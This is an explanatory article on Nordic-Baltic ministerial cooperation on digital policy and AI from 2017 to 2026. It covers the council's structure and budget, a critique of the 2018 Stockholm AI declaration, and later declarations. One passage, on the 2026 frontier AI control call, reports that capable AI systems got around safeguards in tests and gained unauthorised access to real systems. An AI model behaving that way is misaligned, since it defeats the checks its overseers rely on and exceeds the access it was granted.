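# The Nordic Council of Ministers for Digitalisation and Nordic-Baltic Cooperation on AI since 2018

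## The council: members, chairs, secretariat and powers

The Nordic Council of Ministers for Digitalisation brings together the ministers responsible for digital policy in the Nordic and Baltic countries to agree on common aims and fund shared projects. It is known as MR-DIGITAL, where MR stands for *ministerråd*, the Scandinavian word for a council of ministers. Eleven governments send a minister: Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden; the self-governing territories of Greenland, the Faroe Islands and Åland; and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The council dates from 2017 and began with practical matters such as electronic identification and 5G networks. It took up artificial intelligence in May 2018, when the ministers signed a one-page declaration in Stockholm.

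MR-DIGITAL is part of the Nordic Council of Ministers, which, despite its singular name, consists of several councils, each responsible for one policy field. Governments cooperate through the Nordic Council of Ministers, while the Nordic Council is a separate body for members of parliament. The Nordic Council has 87 elected members: twenty each from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden and seven from Iceland, with the territories' members counted in the Danish and Finnish delegations (Edvardsen, 2026, *Greenland’s Prime Minister*). Both bodies are based on the Helsinki Treaty (*Treaty of Cooperation between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden*, 1962). Under the treaty, the parliamentarians can propose, advise and recommend, but the ministers make the decisions.

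### From a conference in Oslo to a council

Norway held the yearly presidency of the Nordic Council of Ministers in 2017. Two Norwegian ministers, Jan Tore Sanner (local government and modernisation) and Frank Bakke-Jensen (Nordic cooperation and European affairs), used it to call a conference in Oslo on 24 and 25 April (Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, *Invitation to Nordic-Baltic ministerial conference on digitalisation*, 2017). It was the first time the region's digital ministers had met as a group (Nordic Council of Ministers, *Nordic and Baltic regions to co-operate on digitalisation*, 2017).

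The ministers adopted a declaration, *The Nordic-Baltic region: a digital frontrunner*, with three goals: public digital services that work across borders, more competitive businesses, and a digital single market for the region. They wanted people to be able to use their national identity numbers and electronic IDs in neighbouring countries, and to remove unjustified rules that force companies to store data at home. They also agreed to exchange views on EU proposals while the drafts could still change. Ministers from nine governments, not including Greenland and Åland, signed the declaration. It was adopted a little over a year before the Stockholm declaration and does not mention AI.

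In the closing paragraphs, the ministers asked the Nordic Council of Ministers to propose a way of organising the follow-up, through "a decentralized setup where the countries take a leading role". On 30 May the Nordic prime ministers backed the idea of a temporary council. The ministers for cooperation, who run the Nordic Council of Ministers on the prime ministers' behalf, created MR-DIGITAL on 22 June. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *More efficient co-operation on digitalisation* (2017) listed start-up funding of DKK 1 million for that year and promised sufficient funds for 2018 to 2020. MR-DIGITAL first met in Oslo on 8 December, with future priorities, electronic identification and 5G on the agenda, according to NordenBladet's *Minister Anne Berner attends a meeting on digitalisation in Oslo* (2017).

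### Members, and the odd position of the Baltic states

Each of the eleven governments has one seat, but not all of them fill it with a digital minister. The Nordic Council of Ministers lists Iceland's finance minister and Greenland's prime minister as members.

The participants sit as equals but have three kinds of legal standing. The five Nordic states are parties to the Helsinki Treaty and have one vote each. The three territories take part under the same treaty but have no vote. The Baltic states did not sign the treaty, so it gives them no vote and places no duty on them.

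In MR-DIGITAL's daily work, the difference between participating and being a member is hard to see, because Baltic ministers sign the declarations and Baltic officials join the projects. In June 2024 an adviser from the secretariat told national officials in Brussels that the Baltic states were "now a permanent part" of the digital council for the strategy period beginning in 2025, according to the minutes in the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agenda* (2024). Their participation is therefore settled, but they are not members of the Nordic Council of Ministers.

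### Who has chaired it

The presidency rotates among the five Nordic countries, and the presiding country's digital minister chairs MR-DIGITAL. A territory can share the task, as Åland did with Finland in 2025 and the Faroe Islands are doing with Denmark in 2026. The Baltic states are outside the rotation.

Chairs serve for one year and have tended to focus on one or two subjects of their own. Denmark's finance minister led the work in 2020 on a second declaration, Digital North 2.0, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers' Office in Latvia. The declaration set the direction for 2021 to 2024 and tied digitalisation to the green transition, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *The Nordic-Baltic Countries to Strengthen Cooperation on the Digital and Green Transitions* (2020). Finland, which held the chair in 2021, followed with a three-year project on moving between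 countries. *Finland to promote digitalisation during its 2021 Presidency* (2021), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, lists among the project's aims letting pharmacies elsewhere in the region fill Finnish electronic prescriptions. Sirpa Paatero, the Finnish minister of local government, chaired a meeting on digital inclusion in November 2021, according to NordenBladet's *Nordic and Baltic countries take action to promote digital inclusion*.

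Security then moved up the agenda. Half a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the ministers met in Oslo and adopted a declaration on digital security. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Strengthened co-operation on digital security* (2022) linked the declaration directly to the war. Sweden's Erik Slottner devoted the November 2024 meeting to undersea cables, and the Swedish chairmanship also set up a working group of officials on them, according to the Swedish Government's *Nordiskt samarbete 2024* (2025). In Tampere a year later, the ministers discussed the EU's digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity, and adopted a declaration on it, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation* (2025).

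In the table, a dash stands where a name or theme lacks confirmation from an official page.

| Year | Presiding country | Minister | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Norway | Jan Tore Sanner, with Frank Bakke-Jensen | A regional digital single market |
| 2018 | Sweden | — | AI (the Stockholm declaration) |
| 2019 | Iceland | — | — |
| 2020 | Denmark | The finance minister | The green and digital transitions |
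| 2021 | Finland | Sirpa Paatero | Cross-border services, digital inclusion |
| 2022 | Norway | Sigbjørn Gjelsvik | Digital security |
| 2023 | Iceland | — | — |
| 2024 | Sweden | Erik Slottner | Undersea cables |
| 2025 | Finland, with Åland | — | Digital identity wallets |
| 2026 | Denmark, with the Faroe Islands | Caroline Stage Olsen until 3 June, then Christina Egelund | "Connected in changing times" (motto of the whole presidency) |
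| 2027 | Norway | Torgeir Micaelsen (expected) | AI |

The chair goes with the office of digital minister, so it changed hands during Denmark's 2026 term. Caroline Stage Olsen was minister when the term began. A new government took office on 3 June, and Christina Egelund received the digital portfolio together with science and higher education. In Norway, Torgeir Micaelsen succeeded Karianne Tung as minister on 11 September 2026 and, barring another reshuffle, will chair in 2027.

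### How a decision gets made

The Helsinki Treaty makes the presidency responsible for starting initiatives and provides for committees of national officials and a permanent secretariat, based in Copenhagen, to assist the ministers. MR-DIGITAL's committee, HNG-DIGITAL, is a group of senior officials that prepares the ministers' decisions and follows up on them. The presiding country's minister chairs the council, and one of its officials chairs HNG-DIGITAL.

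The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic roadmap for Digitalisation 2025-2030* (2024) set a deadline of 26 April 2024 for public comment on the council's draft programme for 2025 to 2030. By late June the secretariat was revising the draft in response to the comments. HNG-DIGITAL met in Copenhagen on 19 September with Sweden in the chair, and the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Agenda HNG Digital meeting #3* (2024) set aside ten minutes for approving the final text. The ministers approved it the next day (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2024).

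The ten-minute agenda slot and the approval one day later suggest that the real negotiation was already over. The ministers did not meet in Stockholm until 8 November, so they probably gave their September approval in writing. The officials certainly decide matters in writing between meetings, since their agenda also covered "silence procedures", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. The same agenda set aside an hour and three quarters for the 2025 to 2027 work plan, including whether the council should run larger programmes, and twenty minutes for following up a forum on AI.

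Once the ministers have agreed, the countries do most of the work. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic co-operation on digitalisation* describes how national authorities run the projects and the secretariat coordinates them. This is roughly the decentralised setup the ministers asked for in 2017. Larger programmes have an extra layer of governance. The programme for cross-border digital services belongs to MR-DIGITAL and HNG-DIGITAL, but a committee of national representatives governs it, according to the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency's *The CBDS programme*.

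National agencies can also propose initiatives. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency proposed NoBaReg, a working group in which officials compare how they implement EU rules on data, and the Nordic Council of Ministers approved it in April 2022. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation*, the Norwegian agency coordinated the group until 2024 and its Danish counterpart took over for 2025 and 2026. The group reports to HNG-DIGITAL.

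The secretariat has advisers for the field but no technical staff to build things. Cecilia Leveaux, a senior adviser, presented the draft programme to the officials in Brussels in June 2024. According to the minutes of that meeting, the Nordic Council of Ministers did not yet have "a defined home" for AI within the organisation, six years after the ministers signed their declaration on the subject.

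### Money

MR-DIGITAL had DKK 20.4 million (about €2.7 million) in 2025, up from DKK 20.0 million the year before, according to the budget of the Nordic Council of Ministers (2025). This was just under 2 per cent of the total budget of DKK 1,070 million. The ministers for sustainable growth had about eight times as much as MR-DIGITAL, and those for environment and climate about five times as much.

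A sum of this size can pay for coordinators, meetings, studies and modest joint projects. Computing centres or training a leading AI model would cost more, and the money would have to come from national governments, the EU or companies.

The digital ministers do not control all of the organisation's spending in their field. The ministers for cooperation divide up the budget, and in 2024 they agreed to support a Nordic AI centre from a programme that cuts across policy fields. The Nordic Council, the parliamentarians' otherwise advisory body, also has some power over the budget. Under the Helsinki Treaty it can propose different priorities within the total that the ministers set, and the ministers have to comply except in extreme circumstances.

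### What binds whom

Decisions of the Nordic Council of Ministers require unanimity among the five states, though an abstention does not block a decision. Procedural matters need only a simple majority, and the presidency has the casting vote. Decisions bind all five countries, but if a country's constitution requires parliamentary consent, the decision binds no country until that parliament consents. The territories are bound only to the extent that they accede under their own statutes of self-government.

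The treaty's legal force is limited in AI policy because it applies to decisions, which clearly include approving a programme or a budget. In declarations, ministers state what they want and what they intend to do. The Baltic ministers sign these on the same terms as the others, although the treaty does not apply to them. The declaration of April 2017 cannot have been a decision of MR-DIGITAL, which did not exist yet. The later declarations are also safest read as political commitments, unless their wording clearly goes further. The treaty provides no court and no penalty for a government that does nothing, and rules that bind companies or public authorities must still come from national parliaments or the EU.

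The council's legal status is somewhat unclear. It began as an ad hoc body, and the Nordic Council of Ministers' membership page gives its term as 2017 to 2024. The original funding commitment ran only to 2020, so the later date looks like an extension to match Digital North 2.0. The council has continued to operate since its listed term ended. In September 2024 the ministers approved a programme that runs to 31 December 2030, and in 2025 the council had its own budget line and the ministers met in November. Approving a work programme does not itself make the council permanent, and the documents that carry MR-DIGITAL past 2024 do not record a formal decision to do so.

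### Greenland's warning

The membership rules are in dispute. In March 2026 the Nordic governments appointed a commission to draft a new Helsinki Treaty under which Greenland, the Faroe Islands and Åland could take part on equal terms. The commission missed its deadline, which was the Nordic Council's session in Helsinki in late October. According to Edvardsen, Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, told the session that there might be no political support in Greenland for staying in the Nordic Council of Ministers without a willingness to continue towards full equality. Nielsen wants a solution before the end of the year. The Faroese prime minister, Beinir Johannesen, also pressed for a quick conclusion but preferred to let the commission finish.

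Nielsen's complaint is about the whole organisation and does not mention digital policy. If Greenland withdrew, it would still leave its seat in MR-DIGITAL empty, which the membership page assigns to the prime minister. The council could continue to take decisions, because only the five states count towards the treaty's quorum.

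## The 2018 declaration on AI, clause by clause

The Stockholm declaration followed two European initiatives on AI in April 2018. In October 2017, the EU's heads of government had asked the European Commission for a common approach to AI. Twenty-four EU member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in Brussels on 10 April, agreeing to work together on research, public data, skills and ethics. On 25 April, the Commission published its plan, *Artificial intelligence for Europe* (2018), which aimed to increase public and private investment, prepare for social and economic change, and establish a suitable ethical and legal framework.

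On 14 May 2018 in Stockholm, the digital ministers of ten governments signed the Nordic Council of Ministers' *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region* (2018), in which they welcomed the Commission's plan and supported the Brussels declaration. Seven of the ten governments had signed the Brussels declaration five weeks earlier: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden. Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Åland had not. Greenland is not among the governments listed in the Stockholm text, and no reason is given. The ministers also claim, incorrectly, that all ten of them had adopted the 2017 declaration, which Åland did not sign.

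Bjarni Benediktsson, the finance minister, signed the declaration for Iceland. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines aptly described it as a "letter of intent" in *The Nordic and Baltic seek to maintain leadership in AI*.

### The seven points

The ministers' overall aim was to promote the use of AI "to serve humans better". The declaration then lists seven points under the words "We will collaborate on". This wording commits governments only to joint work, so a government that takes part has kept its promise even if the work produces nothing.

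In the first clause, on skills, the governments undertook to improve training so that more authorities, companies and organisations could use AI. Statistics could show whether use rose, but not whether the ministers' collaboration caused the rise, and the ministers set no baseline or target. The Government of Sweden's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018), published the same month, was more specific, calling for more further training for working graduates and for AI to be taught in non-technical degrees. The Brussels signatories had also agreed to discuss how AI would affect jobs and how to limit the harm, but the Stockholm declaration does not mention jobs.

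On data, the ministers promised to improve access so that AI could provide better services to people and businesses. The subject was well chosen, since Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, had just concluded in *Artificial intelligence in Swedish business and society* (2018) that poor access to data was a crucial limit in most areas. But the ministers did not specify any datasets, or any rules they meant to change, so an outsider could not check whether they kept the promise. They also did not say how to reconcile wider access with privacy, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would begin to apply eleven days later.

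The point on ethics is the easiest to check, because guidelines either exist or do not. The governments committed to developing guidelines, standards, principles and values on "when and how" to use AI. The word "when" leaves room for deciding not to use AI, which none of the other points does. The ministers did not say whether they wanted one joint set of guidelines or several national ones, so a government could count its own guidelines as meeting the commitment. Six years later, the Nordic countries still had no joint strategy. In *Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group* (2024), experts brought together by Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers, recommended that the countries write one.

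The ministers stated the objective that the infrastructure, hardware, software and data behind AI should follow standards that make systems compatible, secure and portable, but they picked no standard or standards body. Official summaries of this clause differ. The Government of Sweden's *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region* (2018) described it as "working for international standards", while the OECD's *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025), an entry in a register of AI policies, describes the governments as developing standards themselves. Under the Swedish reading, a joint proposal to a standards body would be good evidence of action, though the original wording does not require one.

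The safest of the declaration's seven promises was to "ensure" AI a prominent place in European discussions of the digital single market, though it sounds like the firmest. The Commission had published its AI plan three weeks earlier, so AI would have been prominent in Brussels whatever the Nordic and Baltic governments did. A harder test would be whether they jointly changed EU policy, which would have required a shared position. The EU certainly influenced the Nordic countries. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (2021), a study based on policy documents and interviews, found that central ideas from the EU's AI policy had entered Nordic public documents, to degrees that varied by country.

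The governments also agreed to avoid "unnecessary regulation" in a fast-moving field. Nobody can check whether they have done so, because any government can call its own rules necessary, and both supporters and opponents of a new law could cite the commitment. Sweden was fairly open to rules at the time, and in its national approach the government wanted to push for standards and regulations that promote AI and prevent risks. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government of Sweden, 2026) instead calls for simpler rules and opposes new AI legislation until the right standards are in place.

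Last, the ministers agreed to use the structure of the Nordic Council of Ministers for the work. Meeting agendas and budgets could show whether they did. The ministers did not assign the work to MR-DIGITAL, its committee of officials or anyone else, which may help explain why no part of the organisation was clearly responsible for AI even in 2024.

### What the ministers meant by AI

A footnote defines AI both as the intelligence that people attribute to a computer system and as the field of research that builds systems with intelligent behaviour. Vinnova used a similar two-part definition in the same month. Both definitions are somewhat circular, since they explain artificial intelligence in terms of intelligence. The footnote also gives a more practical description of AI as a collection of tools with which machines can "perceive, learn and make decisions similar to human abilities".

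The European Commission had defined AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The Stockholm version leaves out goals and autonomy, so an official trying to decide which software a law covers would get little help from it. This hardly matters for the declaration itself, which imposes no legal duties.

### The claim about growth

The declaration's only figure is in its claim that widespread use of AI "can double the economic growth potential in the long term". The source is Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* (2016), a report from the consultancy Accenture, which modelled the effect with Frontier Economics.

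Purdy and Daugherty compared two scenarios for 2035 in each of twelve rich countries. The baseline used the growth rate expected without AI, and the other assumed that the economy had fully absorbed AI. For the second scenario, they treated work as a range of tasks that either a person or a machine could do, and estimated the share machines could do from earlier research on automation by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They assumed that countries would achieve half of that technical potential by 2035 and that employment would stay constant in the long run. They then adjusted the results for each country's ability to absorb new technology, judged by factors such as digital infrastructure and regulation.

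Only two of the ten signatories are among the twelve countries.

| Country | Growth in 2035 without AI | Growth in 2035 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Finland | 2.1% | 4.1% |

For these two countries, "double" is a fair summary of the model's results. It is less accurate for some of the others, such as Britain, where growth rises from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent. The model has no results for Denmark, Norway, Iceland, the Baltic states or the island territories. Its estimates depend on each country's mix of occupations and its capacity to absorb technology, so the Swedish result cannot simply be applied to Lithuania. But the declaration makes the claim straight after a sentence about the potential of AI for "the Nordic and Baltic countries", and a reader would naturally apply it to all of them.

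The size of the effect also depends heavily on how AI is modelled. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes labour and capital more productive. Purdy and Daugherty treated AI as a new factor of production alongside them, a hybrid of the two. In their figures for the United States, treating AI as an ordinary productivity improvement makes the economy $897 billion larger than the baseline in 2035. Treating it as a new factor adds another $7,408 billion, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain comes from that assumption.

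The forecast could still prove correct, since 2035 is nine years away. But it only estimates how fast these economies would grow if AI spread as widely and worked in the way Accenture assumed. The ministers kept the condition by writing "widespread use" and "can", but left out the year, the countries and the assumption that most affects the result. Accenture also sells technology consulting, so a second source for the only number in the text would be useful. Vinnova reported that most assessments found growth could be twice as fast with high use of AI as with low use, which is a different comparison from AI against no AI.

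### Risk as a competitive advantage

The ministers warned against underestimating the challenges and called for attention to "ethical and other risks". They did not specify these risks, stating only that countries which manage risks responsibly will do better in international competition and have better public services.

A very similar sentence appears in the Swedish national approach, so one text is probably the source of the other's wording. The Swedish document is more concrete about the risks, with examples such as biased data, discrimination, new kinds of cyberattack and disinformation. Neither document mentions losing control of very capable AI systems, a risk that ministers took up years later.

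The idea that ethical AI gives a country a competitive advantage was common in Nordic policy at the time. *Nordic lights?* (Dexe and Franke, 2020) examined it in eight official documents from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The paper looked for five ethical principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability) and for reasons why following them should make a country more competitive. It found possible reasons, such as the advantage of moving first, and measures, such as influencing international standards. Both the principles and the link to competitiveness were present in the documents, but neither was set out explicitly. This criticism also fits the Stockholm declaration well, although the paper studied national policies. The ministers assert the advantage in one sentence and do not explain how it would arise.

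Cory Robinson of Linköping University took a more cultural approach in a chapter of Larsson and colleagues' *Human-Centred AI in the EU* (2020). Robinson searched the four countries' national strategies for openness, transparency and trust, values commonly associated with the Nordic countries. The Finnish strategy had 41 references to trust, the Norwegian 40, the Danish 6 and the Swedish 2. These counts are crude because the documents differ greatly in length, and Sweden's was only twelve pages. But Robinson also read the passages closely and found the Swedish text's brevity and vagueness "concerning". This is relevant because Sweden took charge of the regional work in the same month. The declaration is even shorter, and "trust" appears in it once, in the list of things that technical standards should make possible.

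### Is a text like this worth signing?

The declaration sets no budget or deadline, names no responsible body and requires no reporting. It takes effect on the date of signature, according to its last line, but contains little to implement. The OECD register lists it as non-binding and, as of July 2025, still active.

There is a reasonable case for choosing a page of shared aims over binding rules. The ten governments had different obligations under EU law. Some were EU members, Norway and Iceland adopted much of EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the Faroe Islands were outside both. Binding rules on data, for example, would have had to fit all of them, and several parliaments might have had to approve them. Shared aims avoided that and left room to adjust as the technology changed. Informal texts can also lead to further policy. Shortly before the Stockholm meeting, HIIG's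 *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), from a Berlin institute for internet research, suggested that the "informal agreement" signed in Brussels might have more long-term impact than that spring's Facebook scandal. The European Commission later built a coordinated AI plan on that agreement.

The argument against the declaration is that a government could sign it in Stockholm and do nothing, and no one could show that it had broken a commitment. The aims are so broad that almost any later AI project could also count as a result of the declaration. NordForsk, the Nordic research funding organisation, traces a Nordic focus on AI back to the declaration, which shows that officials remembered it but not that it changed what any government did.

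The Brussels declaration is the best comparison, and it supports the critics, though not their argument about legal force, since it was no more binding than the Stockholm one. But its signatories committed themselves to "a regular assessment" of progress, and the Commission had the staff and the mandate to turn the declaration into a plan. The Stockholm ministers could have added a yearly report without making anything legally binding. Because they didn't, the follow-up depended on whoever took the lead.

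### Sweden takes the lead

Sweden held the presidency in 2018. On the day of the signing, its digital minister, Peter Eriksson, promised that Sweden would lead the cooperation into its next stage by "moving the work forward and proposing necessary measures", according to the Swedish government's announcement. The announcement listed four of the declaration's seven points: skills, data, ethics and standards. It left out the EU, regulation and the use of the Nordic Council of Ministers. The lead role appears only in the announcement, not in the declaration, so the other nine governments did not put in writing what Sweden should deliver or by when.

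There is no known public record of Sweden proposing a measure under this role between 2018 and 2020. Officials may have circulated proposals that never became public, so this is weak evidence that Sweden did nothing. It is unclear whether Sweden's lead on AI was meant to outlast its presidency.

Sweden's national approach to AI gives some idea of its priorities. The government wrote that a small country with a small home market needed partners abroad, and it called the EU "an important arena". It did not mention Nordic or Baltic cooperation.

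## What the ministers have agreed on AI since 2018

The digital ministers adopted their next general declaration, Digital North 2.0, on 1 October 2020, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers' Office in Latvia. Its headline goals for 2021 to 2024 were digital services that work across borders, green growth through better use of data, and a leading role for the region in the EU and beyond. AI was no longer a headline goal, and the Danish Agency for Digital Government's summary of the declaration does not mention it.

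In 2020 the ministers kept some of the Stockholm commitments but reworded them. They still wanted more data sharing, influence in Europe and "responsible use" of new technology. But they now wanted data mainly to help with climate change and the pandemic, whereas in 2018 they had wanted it so that AI could improve services.

### The prime ministers take up disinformation

The Nordic prime ministers took up AI as a threat to democracy when they met in Oslo on 31 October 2023. They gave the ministers for cooperation three tasks, which the Icelandic Prime Minister's Office published as *Nordic digital resilience* (2023). The first was to track how states and others use AI to spread disinformation, and to explore setting up a Nordic taskforce on it. The second was to look for ways to give researchers access to data, so that outsiders could monitor how digital platforms affect democracy. The third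 was to explore how the countries could jointly resist AI threats to democracy, including in small communities at special risk. The prime ministers were building on April 2023 recommendations from the Nordic Think Tank for Tech and Democracy, which the Nordic Council of Ministers had formed.

This was more specific than the 2018 reference to "ethical and other risks", because the prime ministers named one kind of harm and one kind of remedy. The wording was still cautious, since a government can "explore" a taskforce without setting one up.

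The prime ministers also bypassed MR-DIGITAL and gave the work to the ministers for cooperation. The Baltic governments took no part. This may partly explain why it was still unclear the following summer which part of the organisation was responsible for AI.

### The programme for 2025 to 2030

In September 2024 the digital ministers approved the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024), which sets the direction of their work. Its three goals are for the region to lead in combining the digital and green transitions; to be secure, connected and integrated; and to make its digital transformation inclusive and centred on people. The ministers listed nine subgoals under these.

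The programme's review of global trends includes a paragraph on AI. The ministers expected AI to bring growth and productivity, but did not repeat the 2018 claim that it could double the growth potential. They were also more specific about the dangers, warning that AI could affect public decisions and democratic debate through biased algorithms, misinformation and disinformation.

Only one of the nine subgoals mentions AI. Its aim is the "trustworthy, secure, responsible, and sustainable use of technology", including AI. The ministers suggested specific work for some other subgoals, such as technical discussions on 5G or shared frameworks for digital identity. For this one, they wrote that the region could set an example in using technology and managing its risks and that MR-DIGITAL provides a platform for cooperation, but they left nearly all the specifics to the work plans.

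The programme is more useful on regulation. In 2018 the ministers worried about unnecessary rules. Six years later they worried about rules that differ between countries, because each government implements EU law in its own way and the differences hinder cross-border cooperation. Their answer was to work together on both new and existing EU rules. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want fewer rules and also want the remaining ones to match, but the later position assumes that there will be rules.

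Unlike the Stockholm declaration, the programme provides for an evaluation. The ministers divided the programme into two work plans, for 2025 to 2027 and 2028 to 2030, with an evaluation at the mid-point. They can then use the findings to adjust the programme and design the second plan. The secretary general and the ministers can also order evaluations at other times. The programme sets no indicators for AI, so the evaluators will first have to decide what counts as success.

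### Stockholm, November 2024

The ministers met in Stockholm on 8 November, seven weeks after approving the programme. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development announced the meeting without giving a year, but it mentioned an AI forum held on 30 August, which the forum's organisers, DI Digital, Digital Dogme and the ADD Project (2025), date to 2024. *Strengthened cooperation on the safety of critical underwater infrastructure* (2024), a news item dated 22 November 2024 on the Nordic Council of Ministers' Lithuanian site, norden.lt, also refers to a recent ministerial meeting in Stockholm.

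The Latvian ministry said the meeting focused particularly on AI. The ministers continued discussing a Nordic AI centre, which later became New Nordics AI. Latvia expected the centre to promote harmonised regulation and the exchange of knowledge. Latvia's minister, Inga Bērziņa, called close regional cooperation on AI "an essential prerequisite" for the countries' development.

The ministers discussed both AI and undersea cables at the meeting, but the joint statement they signed was about the cables (Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation, 2024). They recognised the cables as critical infrastructure and called for spare routes, secure supply chains and more capacity to lay and repair cables, with the EU and NATO involved. The statement mentioned AI once, as one of the technologies that make stronger networks necessary.

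### AI and the rights of persons with disabilities

On 11 June 2025, the digital ministers and the Nordic ministers for health and social affairs issued a joint declaration on AI. It appears to be the digital ministers' first text devoted to AI since 2018. The ministers presented it in New York, at an event held alongside the annual conference of countries that have joined the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

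The ministers committed to promoting disabled people's participation in discussions and decisions on AI at national, Nordic and Baltic level, according to *Ministers issue declaration on artificial intelligence and rights of persons with disabilities* (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2025). They thought AI could help with communication, study, work and independent living, and wanted to avoid discrimination. They also called for protection of personal data and for support with digital skills for disabled people.

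The declaration is narrow, so it is easier to verify than most of the 2018 text. An outsider could check whether disability organisations were represented when a government prepared its next AI strategy. It is harder to say how much influence would count as participation, and the ministry's account mentions no reporting or funding.

### The prime ministers in Tallinn, June 2026

The prime ministers of all eight Nordic and Baltic states went further on 9 June 2026. In a joint statement mostly about defence and Ukraine, they promised to "develop and implement shared and secure AI capabilities" and to cooperate on infrastructure, data and computing capacity (Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers, 2026). They also wanted responsible use of AI in crisis management, security and public services.

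It is easier to check whether shared AI capabilities exist than whether the 2018 promise to collaborate was kept. The prime ministers did not specify what these capabilities would be, who would pay for them or when they would be ready, and they did not assign the work to MR-DIGITAL. Sweden and Lithuania were both part of the statement.

### The call for control of frontier AI

Three months later, on 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal about the most capable AI models. National leaders and foreign ministers from several continents signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. It is not an MR-DIGITAL document, and the Nordic Council of Ministers is not a party to it.

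The leaders gave recent events as their reason. Capable AI systems had got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model is deployed. Independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in all regions should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
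- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies but did not specify who would make the tests compulsory. It could be a parliament, the EU, a new international body or the companies themselves, through their own procedures. The UN demand is weaker still, since it calls only for states to explore an institution.

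Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, called more clearly for legislation. In Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, he called AI a "fantastic technology" that needs stronger regulation if people are to use it safely. Asked what an appeal changes, he conceded that the question was fair but argued that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research.

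Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states were on the list of 21 September.

| State | Signatory on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen, prime minister |
| Estonia | Kristen Michal, prime minister |
| Finland | Alexander Stubb, president, and Petteri Orpo, prime minister |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir, prime minister |
| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president |
| Lithuania | None |
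| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister |
| Sweden | None |

The call remained open to new signatories, but there is no known record of Sweden or Lithuania joining later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. The original list has 21 national signatories from 20 countries, including two from Finland, so the higher count probably does not mean that another country had joined. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. This is a serious weakness, since a testing requirement does little if it excludes the countries where companies build the models.

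### Copenhagen, 6 November 2026

The digital ministers met in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026 and adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to choose and run its critical digital services without depending on a few outside suppliers. According to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), in the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the ministers thought the region had become too reliant on a few providers. *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026) describes the statement as a commitment to reduce that dependence, which affects public services and the wider economy.

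The ministers pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity. Cloud services are computing power and storage that customers rent from a provider's data centres. Small countries that buy together can ask for better terms and agree on common requirements, such as customers being able to move their data to another provider. But joint buying does not by itself reduce dependence on large providers, because the governments may pool their orders and give them to one of those same providers, even if they get a better price.

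The ministers also wanted closer cooperation on the security of undersea cables, following up on their statement from two years earlier. Cloud services depend on cables because a government that stores its data abroad needs a working connection to reach it.

Nordic Defence Sector's report mentions AI only in connection with Norway's plans for the following year, so it gives no reason to think the ministers made a separate commitment on AI in the statement. But Micaelsen's worry in September about a few companies controlling the most advanced AI resembles what the ministers wrote about digital infrastructure in November.

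At the meeting, Norway's minister, Micaelsen, announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be the country's main priority when it chairs the cooperation in 2027. In a press release, the minister said "We must understand the risks" and ensure that people develop and use advanced systems safely. Norway will follow up on the September call. Its other digital priorities are security, sovereignty and a more integrated digital region.

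This is one government's plan for its year in the chair, and the other ministers have not necessarily agreed to it. The call's demand for common standards and shared incident reports would suit MR-DIGITAL best, because the leaders addressed it partly to regional organisations and the council's officials already compare how their countries apply EU rules. Testing frontier models, which the call also covers, is much less realistic for a body with such a small budget and no power over companies.

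Sweden could block a binding decision, and a Nordic-Baltic declaration without Lithuania would look incomplete. The timing is good for Norway because the current work plan ends in 2027 and the ministers will need a new one for 2028 to 2030. If Norway wants frontier AI to stay on the agenda after its year in the chair, the new plan is the obvious place to include it.

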